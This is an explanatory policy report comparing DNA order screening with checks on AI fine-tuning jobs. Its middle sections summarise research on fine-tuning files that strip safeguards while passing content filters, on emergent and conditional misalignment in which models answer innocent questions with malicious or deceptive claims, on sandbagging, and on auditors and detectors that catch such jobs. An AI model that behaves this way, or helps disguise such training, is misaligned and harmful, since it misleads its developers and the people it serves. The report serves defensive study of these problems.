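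Secrecy about results also makes it harder for DNA suppliers to choose a screening tool. Wittmann and colleagues identify the four tools only by number, so suppliers can't learn from the study which two did well without further changes. The researchers describe the uneven performance as a risk for suppliers.

Abel and colleagues suggest dividing access according to need. Researchers who build a screening model would see the sensitive data, trusted suppliers and toolmakers would receive the finished model, and everyone else would send sequences to an online service. A supplier could screen for a toxin without seeing the variants used to train the model. Someone would have to decide who counts as trusted, and smaller companies might wait a long time for approval, but dividing access is still much better than choosing between full publication and none.

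Model providers could fairly easily adopt the same division by publishing their error rates and showing the test questions and exact thresholds only to auditors who agree to keep them confidential. The Microsoft-led follow-up set a useful precedent by publishing performance scores for four commercially sensitive tools while keeping the test data private.

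## Orders divided among several companies

A DNA supplier can judge only the order it receives, however good its screening is. If a customer divides a hazardous order among several companies, each may receive a part that gives it no reason to refuse. Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, worries that AI will help people prepare such split orders, with parts that "appear harmless when reviewed separately". No supplier can solve this alone, and IFP calls it a coordination problem as much as a technical one.

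### Test purchases

Pooling information about orders helps only if suppliers screen competently. In a purchase test that MIT researchers reported in 2024, many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. The method was "hotly debated", according to IFP. Suppliers and government officials have helped develop other tests, which IFP says support the same broad conclusion. IFP's authors worked with EBRC on one of these tests and reviewed evidence from two more, conducted in 2023 and 2024. Nobody has published the results, partly to avoid revealing weaknesses, so outsiders can't check whether they resolve the objections to the MIT test.

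*Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (Weathers, 2025) reports that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium has endorsed legislation that extends beyond federally funded buyers. Government policy has also moved from suppliers' own declarations towards NIST's red-team tests under NSTM-6.

IFP wants more suppliers to start screening before the field works on harder technical problems. That priority seems right, because split orders matter most once nearly every company screens what it sells.

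### A lower threshold

The US government's main response so far has been to lower the screening threshold to 50 nucleotides. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* links this change to advances in biotechnology and changes in the market. A lower threshold lets a supplier recognise more hazardous parts without knowing about other suppliers' orders. Wittmann and colleagues found that the better screening tools can already do this.

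According to 王, Esvelt thinks a threshold on sequence length is not enough, because it doesn't deal with somebody who buys from several suppliers. The criticism is fair, since under any threshold each company still judges its own part of the order separately.

Lowering the threshold further would help somewhat, but shorter pieces carry less information, which makes dangerous ones harder to tell from harmless ones. More companies would also have to take part. IFP counts 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA and estimates that up to five times as many companies make short pieces, which would be up to 1,000. Monrad and colleagues plan to work on screening shorter sequences anyway. They wrote in November 2026 that technical advances had made gene-length screening insufficient on its own.

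### One customer's orders over time

A supplier can also compare each new order with the same customer's past purchases. This requires no help from competitors, so suppliers could start with it. They will have the data because of the record-keeping rule in NSTM-6.

Some harmless customers would trigger alerts. A vaccine laboratory might order several parts of one viral gene over a few months because its first experiment failed. A supplier that already knows the laboratory could ask about the project once and keep the answer on file. Shared laboratory accounts are less of a problem here because they keep the whole group's orders together.

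A supplier sees only its own sales, but an independent screener that works for several suppliers sees more. Mehta and Hopkins want to expand the American market for such screeners mainly for other reasons, but a larger market could also help with split orders. NTI notes that under NSTM-6, verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. Those authorities could then notice that two reports concern the same buyer. Nobody would connect unflagged orders unless suppliers allowed their screener to compare them.

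### The split-order duty in S. 3741

S. 3741, the U.S. Senate bill that would cover every buyer, would require suppliers' screening protocols to "include the ability for privacy-preserving submission of information" about orders for potential sequences of concern. The information would go to a mechanism for detecting orders split across suppliers. The Commerce Department or an independent organisation of its choice could run this mechanism.

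Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025*, an advocacy group's summary of the bill, describes this as a requirement to implement mechanisms that detect split orders. The bill's wording is weaker, because a supplier could have the ability to submit information without any duty to do so, and the bill doesn't separately order anyone to build the mechanism. The Commerce Department could close both gaps in its regulations, but Congress could do so more reliably by changing a few words. Suppliers would then have a strong reason to take part, since a company that breaks the screening rules could owe up to $750,000 in penalties.

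A lot also depends on how the department interprets "potential". The mechanism will receive little that suppliers haven't already noticed if only orders that closely match the official list count, and too much if almost everything does.

The second problem is easy to underestimate because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of orders. Comparing 10,000 orders means checking about 50 million pairs, so software that wrongly links one harmless pair in a million would produce about 50 false alerts. With 100,000 orders there are about 5 billion pairs, and the same error rate would produce about 5,000 false alerts. The bill is therefore right to limit submissions to orders that raise some concern, even though any limit will miss something.

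### Proposals for a shared clearinghouse

*Protecting DNA Data Storage Biosecurity for an Abiological Application* (Diggans, 2025), a presentation from the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, describes the industry consortium, which has 40 members from ten countries. Members meet monthly to share news, good practice and "concerning experiences", and they have a common form for reporting suspicious orders. This helps suppliers warn one another about a suspicious customer, but a monthly meeting can't compare thousands of orders that nobody found suspicious.

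Weathers, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a more ambitious plan in July 2025. The government would either create a database or encourage the development of a platform for sharing reports. The database or platform would hold flagged sequences, customer profiles and a shared collection of genes that contain sequences of concern. Every screening company could use the gene collection, but only federal agencies, or an organisation acting for them, could see customers and orders from across the industry. Cryptography would let the system find patterns without suppliers handing customer data to their competitors.

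Dividing access this way is sensible because a supplier needs to know only that its own order requires another look, and can know that without seeing a competitor's order. Weathers wanted the government to give an agency the job by October 2026 and asked for money to run the system. In June 2026, IFP described work on an industry-wide clearinghouse as early, with much left to do. The security research organisation MITRE has written a report on the subject, available only on request.

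### Why suppliers don't pool their orders

Companies have good reasons to keep orders confidential. A drug company's DNA order can reveal what it is developing months before it files a patent, and a supplier that leaked the sequence would probably lose the customer. A supplier's customer list is also valuable, since a competitor could use it to win those customers.

S. 3741 would partly address this by exempting customer information in these submissions from freedom-of-information requests where the existing exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information applies. That would protect customers from journalists or competitors who request the government's records, but it wouldn't prevent theft. A database of who buys what, combined with a collection of dangerous genes, would be an attractive target. Weathers therefore asks for encryption, strict access controls and continuous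 monitoring of the databases that hold dangerous sequences.

Customers' privacy is a concern even if nobody steals their data. A researcher who buys from three suppliers may reasonably expect none of them to know about the others. If the clearinghouse links her orders by mistake, she may face questions from all three and will need a way to correct the record.

Competition law also makes this difficult, because authorities are suspicious when competitors exchange information about customers and sales. A government-run mechanism, or an independent one that returns only alerts, would be much safer legally than direct exchanges between sales departments. S. 3741 contains no exemption from competition law. Congress gave companies such an exemption in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats, and a similar clause in S. 3741 would reassure cautious lawyers.

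Running the system would probably cost more than building it, because somebody has to investigate each alert, and two or more suppliers may have to hold their orders while they wait. S. 3741 provides no money for either. If suppliers had to pay, some would probably stay out unless the law made everyone participate.

### Screening without seeing the order

Privacy-preserving screening removes some of these objections. SecureDNA's system, for example, scrambles an order cryptographically before comparing it with a similarly protected list of hazards. The supplier learns whether there is a match, and the system's operator doesn't have to read the customer's sequence. IFP reports that the system can screen pieces shorter than the NSTM-6 threshold with few false alarms.

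Linking orders to one another requires a system to store something about each order, including the harmless-looking ones, whereas comparing every order with the same list does not. Cryptography can reduce what the system has to store, but the more it deletes, the less it can link later. SecureDNA can recognise very short pieces, which reduces the need for links because a supplier can catch more hazardous parts by itself, but this ability doesn't show one supplier what another has sold.

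Shared customer credentials might be more practical. IFP points out that besides avoiding repeated checks, they could reveal suspicious activity across companies, because every company would know the customer by the same credential. This would work best if suppliers required the credential for every sequence of concern, rather than letting customers choose when to use it.

### Four levels of review for fine-tuning

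A model provider can review a single training example, a whole file, all the jobs from one account, or jobs at several providers. Research has found that reviewing examples one at a time is not enough. The table compares these levels of review with their DNA counterparts and with the checks that OpenAI and Microsoft have published.

| Level of review | DNA counterpart | Published checks on fine-tuning |
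|---|---|---|
| One example | One stretch of an order | OpenAI and Microsoft both search training files for harmful content |
| A whole file | A complete order | OpenAI may reject a file for what it would make a model do; both companies test the finished model |
| All of an account's jobs | One customer's orders over time | Neither company describes comparing a job with earlier ones |
| Jobs at several providers | Orders placed with several suppliers | Neither company describes a shared check |

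The test of the finished model already covers the combined effect of a whole file, but reviewing an account's jobs together would still help. OpenAI and Microsoft both tell customers whose jobs fail to revise their data and try again, so a few failures are normal. But if an account fails five times in a month, a person should look at the whole series. This would help the provider notice someone probing its checks, and help an honest customer whose harmless file keeps failing for reasons the error messages don't explain. Microsoft's record of verdicts would be enough to count failures but not to compare the models' answers.

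Sharing information is less urgent for fine-tuning providers than for DNA suppliers. A customer can join pieces of DNA from two companies, but can't join two hosted models into one, because each provider keeps its own weights. The remaining risk is that a customer whom one provider has rightly refused will go to another that checks less carefully. This could soon matter, as OpenAI's remaining customers look for somewhere else to fine-tune.

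### What model providers tell one another

Model providers have a channel for sharing information about misuse. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. This could include a newly discovered weakness in fine-tuning safeguards. But the agreement did not create a shared record of fine-tuning jobs or customers, so Microsoft might not learn that OpenAI had refused a customer.

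Providers should share descriptions of confirmed attacks rather than every rejection. Other providers can use these descriptions to improve their tests without learning anyone's name. A common list of failed jobs would spread one provider's mistakes to all the others. Providers should share customers' names only after a person has established deliberate misuse.

Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio are working on a broader version of this, which would combine signals of misuse from different parts of the biological supply chain and pass them to law enforcement. Sentinel is also supporting work on a credential that researchers could use with both AI companies and biotechnology suppliers. If model providers accepted it for fine-tuning, a virologist could prove her position once, then use the same credential to order viral DNA and to train a model on influenza papers.

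## Inspecting the data or testing the model: what experiments found

Confirming the virologist's identity with a credential doesn't tell a model provider what her file will do to the model. To find that out, the provider can read the file, test the fine-tuned model, or do both. Experiments since 2023 have shown that harmless-looking files can weaken a model's safeguards and that standard safety tests can miss the damage. In the most direct comparison of the two checks, from October 2025, an AI auditor got its best results when it read the file first and used its contents to decide how to test the model.

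### Files that look harmless

*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, summarises a 2023 study that prompted much of the later research. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, and Llama-2-Chat, a downloadable model from Meta. After training on just ten openly harmful examples, both models answered most harmful requests. The training cost less than $0.20 at OpenAI's prices.

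A check on the file could have caught those ten examples. But the researchers got much the same result with sets of 10 to 100 examples that content moderation tools did not flag. Training on popular public datasets with nothing harmful in them also made the models answer harmful requests more often, though the effect was smaller.

The researchers had not trained the models on bomb-making or malware, yet the models began to help with both. They concluded that fine-tuning had mostly removed safeguards, so the models could provide information they had already learned. Fine-tuning on a file that contains no dangerous information can therefore produce a dangerous model, which limits what a provider can learn by reading the file.

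Both models are now obsolete, but the finding about ordinary data has held up. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, report that other researchers have reproduced it on several families of downloadable models, although results vary even within a family. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) gives an extreme example. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an unsafe-response rate of 1.6% on high-risk medical questions. The rate was 61.2% for UltraMedical, a version of that model fine-tuned for medicine, but only 4.8% for another medical version. A provider that knew only that both versions were being trained on medical material could not have predicted which would become much less safe.

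*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found almost the reverse. In its tests of models that control a robot carer, UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it came from, while three other medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe. The two studies may have used different sizes of UltraMedical, and their questions differed.

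The choice of test questions alone can reverse a result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama model fine-tuned on school maths problems gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on one benchmark, but more often on another. A provider that uses only one standard benchmark may therefore miss damage that other questions would reveal.

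Data inspection could also improve. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safeguards, and that such examples can get past filters for toxic content. It proposes scoring each example by the risk it poses to the model's safety. That risk is a better thing to screen for than offensive wording, but a provider would still want to test the finished model to check the scores.

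### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how training on insecure code can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. The researchers first reported the effect in February 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model answered some ordinary questions with claims that AI should enslave humans. On selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning malicious, deceptive or otherwise contrary to what its developers intended. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. For the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

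These models usually went on refusing openly harmful requests. Models that the researchers had trained to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but did not give malicious answers to other requests. A model that gives malicious advice in response to innocent questions could therefore pass a post-training test that only sends dangerous requests and counts refusals, so the provider also needs to test with ordinary questions.

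Later work suggests that the effect is real but less common than the first results implied. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 downloadable models twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times. Both are very large, so the result offers little reassurance to a company that fine-tunes large commercial models. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that Betley's team had picked the eight questions behind the 20% figure because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

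Schreiber and Goldstein found that providers may be able to prevent much of the damage during training. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and preserved at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. With GPT-4o, they instead lowered the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of examples changes the model. That removed 76.5% of the misalignment and reduced performance on the task very little. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work, but their evidence came from one model with 32 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein's evidence is broader. Gentler training would mostly help customers who do damage by accident, and the provider would have to test the model to find out whether it worked.

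The effect is also hard to measure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training data. Differences in answer length, for example, explained most of the improvement when a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. A provider should therefore record a separate score for each behaviour, because the total can stay the same even when one of them changes a lot.

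The most useful of these studies for screening is *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which examined models trained on a mixture of insecure code and good examples. The GPT-4o versions gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the questions shared a feature with the training data, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. That model would have passed a standard test, but someone who had read the training file would have had a good idea of what other questions to try.

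Reading a customer's fine-tuning file also has limits, because *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* found that a model can acquire traits from another model's output even when that output looks unrelated to those traits.

### An auditor with access to both

Egler and colleagues directly compared data inspection with post-training tests. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, used without extra training. They chose it over the larger Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the dangerous material. A provider that wants an AI auditor may have to arrange an exemption from such safeguards.

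For each fine-tuning job, the auditor had some combination of tools. It could read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole file from another model, ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question, or run code. It could also run a standard benchmark to measure how many of 330 harmful requests a model answered. In a data-informed version of the benchmark, the auditor could adapt the requests to what it had seen in the training file. When it had enough evidence, it wrote a report and gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

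The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make eight harmful models and five harmless ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The auditor examined every model 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set. Two of the harmless models were trained on general instructions and answers, one on proteins and disease, one on text in Kashmiri, and one on insecure code presented as teaching material.

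The table shows the detection rate at three false positive rates. The last column, the AUROC, measures how well the scores rank jobs overall. It is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen audit of a harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect auditor would have an AUROC of 1, and one that guessed would have an AUROC of 0.5.

| What the auditor could use | Detection at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
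|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions and data-informed benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Data, questions and file summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
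| Data, questions, data-informed benchmark and file summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of the previous row, plus running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

At a 1% false positive rate, the auditor caught almost none of the harmful models by questioning them without the data. Using only the standard benchmark caught about a fifth of them, and using only the data caught slightly more. The auditor caught 47.7% when it had the data and could both question the models and adapt the benchmark. With every tool it caught 56.2%, and it caught each of the eight harmful models at least once in its 20 attempts, although some were much harder than others.

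The training file helps an auditor because a fine-tuned model can behave well on most requests but badly in circumstances that resemble its training. The auditor can use the file to identify likely circumstances instead of guessing, then test whether the fine-tuned model misbehaves in them when the original model doesn't. These tests can also clear innocent customers, because a strange file may still produce a safe model.

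Two rows of the table come close to isolating the effect of adapting the benchmark to the file. In both, the auditor had the data, could question the models and could run a benchmark, but it could adapt the benchmark in only one. Adapting it raised detection from 35.6% to 47.7% at a 1% false positive rate, and from 1.9% to 45.3% with no false positives. It gave no advantage at a 5% rate, but most providers couldn't accept stopping one harmless customer in 20, so the results at lower rates matter more.

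### Where more tools made things worse

In the rest of the table, giving the auditor more tools did not always improve detection. With all the tools, it caught only 6.2% of the harmful models at zero false positives, and its AUROC was 0.811, against 0.849 with the data alone. With the data and the ability to question the models, but no benchmark, it caught slightly fewer harmful models at a 1% false positive rate than with the data alone. Adding the file summary to the data-informed benchmark cut detection at the 1% rate from 47.7% to 4.2%, and detection recovered only when the auditor could also run code.

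Egler and colleagues found that extra tools raised the risk scores of harmful models, but also of some harmless ones. The Kashmiri model, for example, did occasionally answer harmful requests, though not very coherently. The auditor also gave the protein model high scores because it mistook the training data for false medical information, which suggests that customers like the virologist could be wrongly flagged. The researchers acknowledge that a strong auditor can make even a harmless model misbehave. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original should help, because a weakness that both share didn't come from the customer's file.

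At a cut-off of 9 out of 10, the auditor flagged a harmless model once in 100 audits. To avoid that one false alarm, a provider would have to raise the cut-off, and the auditor would then detect the problem in only 6.2% of its audits of harmful models, down from 56.2%.

A provider should care more about detection at low false positive rates than about the AUROC, which takes every possible cut-off into account, including ones that would flag a third of all customers. Even so, the combination of data, questions and data-informed benchmark looks like a better choice than the full set of tools. It had the highest AUROC, 0.865, and its detection rate hardly changed when the researchers allowed no false positives. The full set's 56.2% detection rate is higher, but a provider would have more trouble relying on it.

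Pooling several audits also helped. The researchers had ten auditors examine each job, using only the data and the models' answers to their questions. Another auditor then reviewed their work and investigated further. This system caught 49.4% of the harmful models with no false positives, while a single auditor with the same tools caught 5.6%. One auditor may fixate on a few odd examples, but a reviewer with ten reports can see whether the other auditors thought those examples were important.

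### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Nearly all fine-tuning jobs are presumably harmless, so even a 1% false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose again that 10 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are harmful, though the real proportion could be much higher or lower. With a detection rate of 56.2%, the auditor would catch about 6 of the 10 but also flag about 100 harmless jobs, so only about 1 in 19 of its flags would be correct.

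The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (p × d) / [(p × d) + (1 − p) × f]

When only a small proportion of jobs are harmful, reducing the false positive rate matters more than raising the detection rate. If the auditor caught all 10 harmful jobs but still flagged 1% of the harmless ones, about 1 flag in 11 would be correct. If it still caught only 56.2% of the harmful jobs but flagged just 0.1% of the harmless ones, more than 1 flag in 3 would be correct.

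If only 1 in 19 flagged jobs is harmful, a provider shouldn't block them automatically. It would turn away about 100 innocent customers, perhaps including the console company, to stop 6 harmful jobs. But 106 flags are few enough for people to review. Suppose the reviewers recognise nine out of ten harmful jobs and wrongly reject one harmless job in 20. They would block about 5 harmful jobs and 5 harmless ones, sparing about 95 innocent customers and letting through, on average, less than one harmful job that the auditor had flagged. They would still miss the 4 harmful jobs that the auditor never flagged.

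Real reviewers may do worse. If 18 out of 19 flags are false, they will get used to approving flagged jobs, as Laird and colleagues warned about people who review DNA orders. The auditor's written report should help, because a reviewer can check the evidence instead of starting again. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of harmless fine-tuning in several languages, recommends that a native speaker read a blinded sample of answers before anyone trusts a change in safety measured by an automated judge. That would help here too, because a reviewer who doesn't know which answers came from the suspect model is less likely to see signs of misuse in all of them. The provider may struggle to find a suitable reader for a job like the Kashmiri one, but the automated judge is probably least reliable there too.

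Auditing is cheap compared with fine-tuning. Egler and colleagues estimated that an average audit cost about $1 when the auditor could read the data and question the models, while the average fine-tuning job in their experiment cost $120. For 10,000 jobs, that would be $10,000 of auditing against $1.2 million of fine-tuning. If a person spent an hour on each of the 106 flags, at the $54 an hour that the DNA customer-screening study assumed, review would add about $5,700. The better combinations of tools would cost more, and pooling ten audits per job would cost at least $100,000, or about 8% of what the customers paid. The percentage could be higher for the many customers with small, cheap jobs, but even then cost seems a weak reason to skip the audit.

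### How far to trust these figures

The 1% false positive rate is the least certain number in this calculation, because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits. Even if all 100 were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%, which in the example means between 3 and about 540 false alarms. The zero in the pooled result is also uncertain, and is compatible with a true rate of around 3%.

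The audits also weren't independent, because they covered only five harmless models. If one of those models has a real weakness, most of its 20 audits may find it. A commercial provider sees thousands of different jobs, including customer-service scripts, legal documents and medical notes. Egler and colleagues deliberately included difficult harmless cases, so their auditor might do better on the console company's Xbox conversations, but it might do worse on types of job they didn't include.

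Some of the figures in the table are probably interpolated. With the training data alone, detection rises by exactly five percentage points for each extra point of false positives, which suggests that the researchers estimated the 1% result from cut-offs on either side of it. Interpolation is normal when comparing detectors, but it is another reason to ignore small differences, such as 23.1% versus 20.3%.

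The task was harder than average because the researchers picked files whose harmful content would pass content moderation. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of them, though it flagged 10.75% of the lines in HelpSteer, the public dataset behind one of the harmless models. So the experiment is good evidence that a moderation filter isn't enough, but it doesn't measure how many real attempts such a filter would stop. Careless attackers may well upload obviously harmful text. If 6 of the 10 harmful jobs in the example were that crude and the filter caught them all, the auditor would catch about 2 of the remaining 4, and the provider would stop about 8 of the 10.

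The 56.2% also gives equal weight to eight types of attack, though real attackers have no reason to use them equally. Egler and colleagues expect attackers to adapt, so a detection rate measured on known attacks may fall once providers start using the auditor. However, Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model. In a comparison that gave the auditor only the data and questions, it caught 20.3% at a 1% false positive rate, and OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6%. Current models are much more capable, so they could be better at finding harmful jobs, but also at making harmless models misbehave. Nobody appears to have published a replication with newer auditors, although Egler and colleagues released their code. Because the audits are cheap, a provider could run one on a few hundred of its own past jobs and get a far better estimate of the false positive rate.

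### Newer detectors

Several groups have since tried to detect harmful fine-tuning by looking inside the model. A provider that hosts the model can do this easily because it has the weights.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, developed a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They first fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one add-on to make all the copies report those behaviours, and tested it on models not used in its training. On nine models with covertly harmful training, the system was right 57.8% of the time on average when allowed five guesses about each. It identified seven of the nine at least once in five runs.

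That figure measures how often one of five guesses was right, so it isn't directly comparable to Egler's similar 56.2%, which measures how often the auditor would flag a harmful job at a fixed false positive rate. In another test, the add-on reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from models that were deliberately underperforming and in 15.8% of responses from similar models that weren't. A provider would therefore need to confirm the add-on's reports before acting on them.

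*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the internal activity of the original and fine-tuned models as they process the same text. It reports a perfect AUROC of 1.000, even when only 1% of the training examples were harmful. But the main experiments used a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the largest model tested had two billion.

The method did much worse when Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tried it on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.73. Their own detector, TRACE, scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in the same tests. TRACE needs neither the customer's file nor any answers from the model. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and compares the difference with the changes that known harmful and harmless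 training produce. The score is:

s = h / (h + n)

Here h and n are how much of the typical harmful change and the typical harmless change must be added together to best match the change in the customer's model. A score near 1 means the change looks mostly like harmful training. To use TRACE, a provider needs a small collection of reference models for each base model. Four to eight of each kind worked nearly as well as 16.

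There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. Bao and colleagues adapted the rival detectors themselves, and one got an AUROC of only 0.15 in one test, far worse than guessing. Their version of it probably didn't suit the task, and the same could be partly true of their version of CANARY. They also trained the harmful models mainly on openly harmful requests and answers, much of which a content filter would probably catch. TRACE would be more valuable if it also worked on the eight models the AI auditor examined, and somebody should test that next.

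*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares the answers of the original and fine-tuned models across a list of tasks. As with the AI auditor, changes caused by harmless fine-tuning are hard to distinguish from harmful ones. All customers fine-tune a model to change it, so finding a change is little evidence of misuse.

### Whether the two checks complement each other

On this evidence, inspecting the data and testing the model complement each other, mainly because they miss different things. A reviewer may find nothing wrong with ordinary medical data, but a test of the finished model can show that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A standard test may miss a model that misbehaves only in circumstances resembling its training, and a reviewer who has read the training file will have a better idea of where to look.

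A provider benefits less if it runs the checks separately. Suppose it inspected the training data, ran the standard benchmark independently, and flagged any job that failed either check. If the two checks' errors were independent, together they would catch 1 − (0.769 × 0.806), or about 38%, of Egler's harmful models, with a false positive rate of about 2%. When the auditor used the training data to adapt the benchmark, it caught 47.7% with half as many false positives. The published procedures of OpenAI and Microsoft are closer to running the checks separately.

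The case for combining the checks rests mostly on one auditing experiment with 13 models. Dubiński's results on questions that resemble the training data also support it, but the two studies are not fully independent, because two of the harmful models in the auditing experiment were trained on datasets from Betley's team, and Betley also worked on Dubiński's study. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain. It is easier to accept that combining the checks helps, because the provider already has both the file and the model, and an examiner who knows what a model was trained on can ask better questions.

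A sensible procedure would start with a cheap content filter to stop obviously harmful files. An AI auditor would then read each remaining file and use what it finds to choose test questions for both the original and the fine-tuned model. It should also ask every model a fixed set of questions, in case the file gives no hint of the problem. People would review the flagged jobs and could ask the customer for an explanation before refusing a job. If the auditor performed as well as Egler's did, roughly half of the carefully disguised jobs would still get through, so the provider would also have to monitor how customers use the models after release.

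## Records, reports and audits after the sale

Even good screening will miss some harmful fine-tuning jobs and some hazardous DNA orders. The company's options then depend largely on the records it kept and on how quickly somebody notices the mistake. The US government has now written fairly detailed rules for this stage of a DNA sale, but model providers mostly set their own.

### Three activities called an audit

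People use the word "audit" for three different activities. A DNA supplier might discover that it sold part of a dangerous virus to the wrong person the previous summer. It could review everything it sold that summer to see whether it had made the same mistake with other customers. It could investigate the buyer, including what else they ordered and where the material went. Or it could ask an outsider to place trial orders to test whether its screening would catch such an order now.

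A review needs records of every sale, while an investigation needs a lot of detail about one customer and often help from the police. Trial orders require no records, but the tester has to know which orders the supplier should refuse. A company that has passed one kind of audit may never have undergone the others, so customers learn very little from hearing only that it was audited.

### Eight years of DNA records

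NSTM-6 requires approved suppliers to keep records of their screening and their interactions with customers for at least eight years, according to CITI Program. A decision to sell often rests on an exchange of emails. If a biologist explained why she needed a viral gene, a reviewer can read her explanation years later and judge whether the supplier should have accepted it. HHS recommended the same period in 2010 because US law allows eight years for prosecuting certain terrorism offences.

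A supplier's records end at the first delivery, so the 2023 ASPR guidance recommends that everyone who passes on a sequence of concern record the transfer, including a scientist who gives a tube to a colleague. NSTM-6 will replace the relevant parts of that guidance once it is fully in force. The advice on transfers should be kept, because without transfer records an investigator could trace the material only as far as the original customer.

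The June 2026 *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, printed in GEN, argues that records help when individual sequences "would not raise concern in isolation", and that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know someone can trace it. The second argument is convincing for a scientist with a job and a reputation to lose, but weaker for somebody who ordered under a false name.

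Many of the largest suppliers already record orders voluntarily, according to the letter, so the new duty will mostly affect smaller ones. They will spend more on protecting eight years of customers' trade secrets from thieves than on storage, which will cost almost nothing. A million genes of 3,000 nucleotides each would take up about three gigabytes as plain text, which fits on a phone.

### Reporting flagged orders

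The 2024 framework already asked suppliers to report suspicious orders. NTI explains that under NSTM-6, suppliers will report any concerns they can't resolve, and screeners will also report directly to authorities such as the FBI. A supplier afraid of losing a good customer will no longer be able to quietly ignore a flag.

The drawback of having screeners report every flagged order to the authorities is that most flagged orders are harmless. If screeners handled a million orders a year and flagged 1% of them, the authorities would receive 10,000 reports, perhaps ten of which deserved an investigation. They would also accumulate records on many vaccine researchers who had ordered material for their funded research. The supplier's report is likely to be much more useful, because it comes after someone has asked the customer for an explanation.

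NIST will set standard timelines and procedures for these reports. It would make sense to let screeners send routine flags in a form that software can search, and add a note later if the supplier clears the customer. Suppliers would telephone about the few orders that still worry them.

### From declarations to tests

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's online guide, *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, offered a sample form for suppliers declaring their own compliance with the 2024 framework. It also gave buyers a list of companies that had made the declaration. In a typical declaration, Eurofins Genomics "self-attests to complying with the framework" (*US framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening compliance*).

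Such a declaration has some value, because a company that lies in public takes a legal risk. But an honest company can be wrong about its own screening. Its managers may sign without knowing that tired reviewers approve nearly every flagged request.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group for which Weathers proposed a shared database, criticized declarations more harshly. In its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), ARI blamed them for "dangerous gaps" in screening. It wanted independent assessors to audit suppliers, stress-test them, and red-team their checks on sequences and customers. It also wanted a common method for scoring the risk of an order, so that suppliers would apply the rules in the same way.

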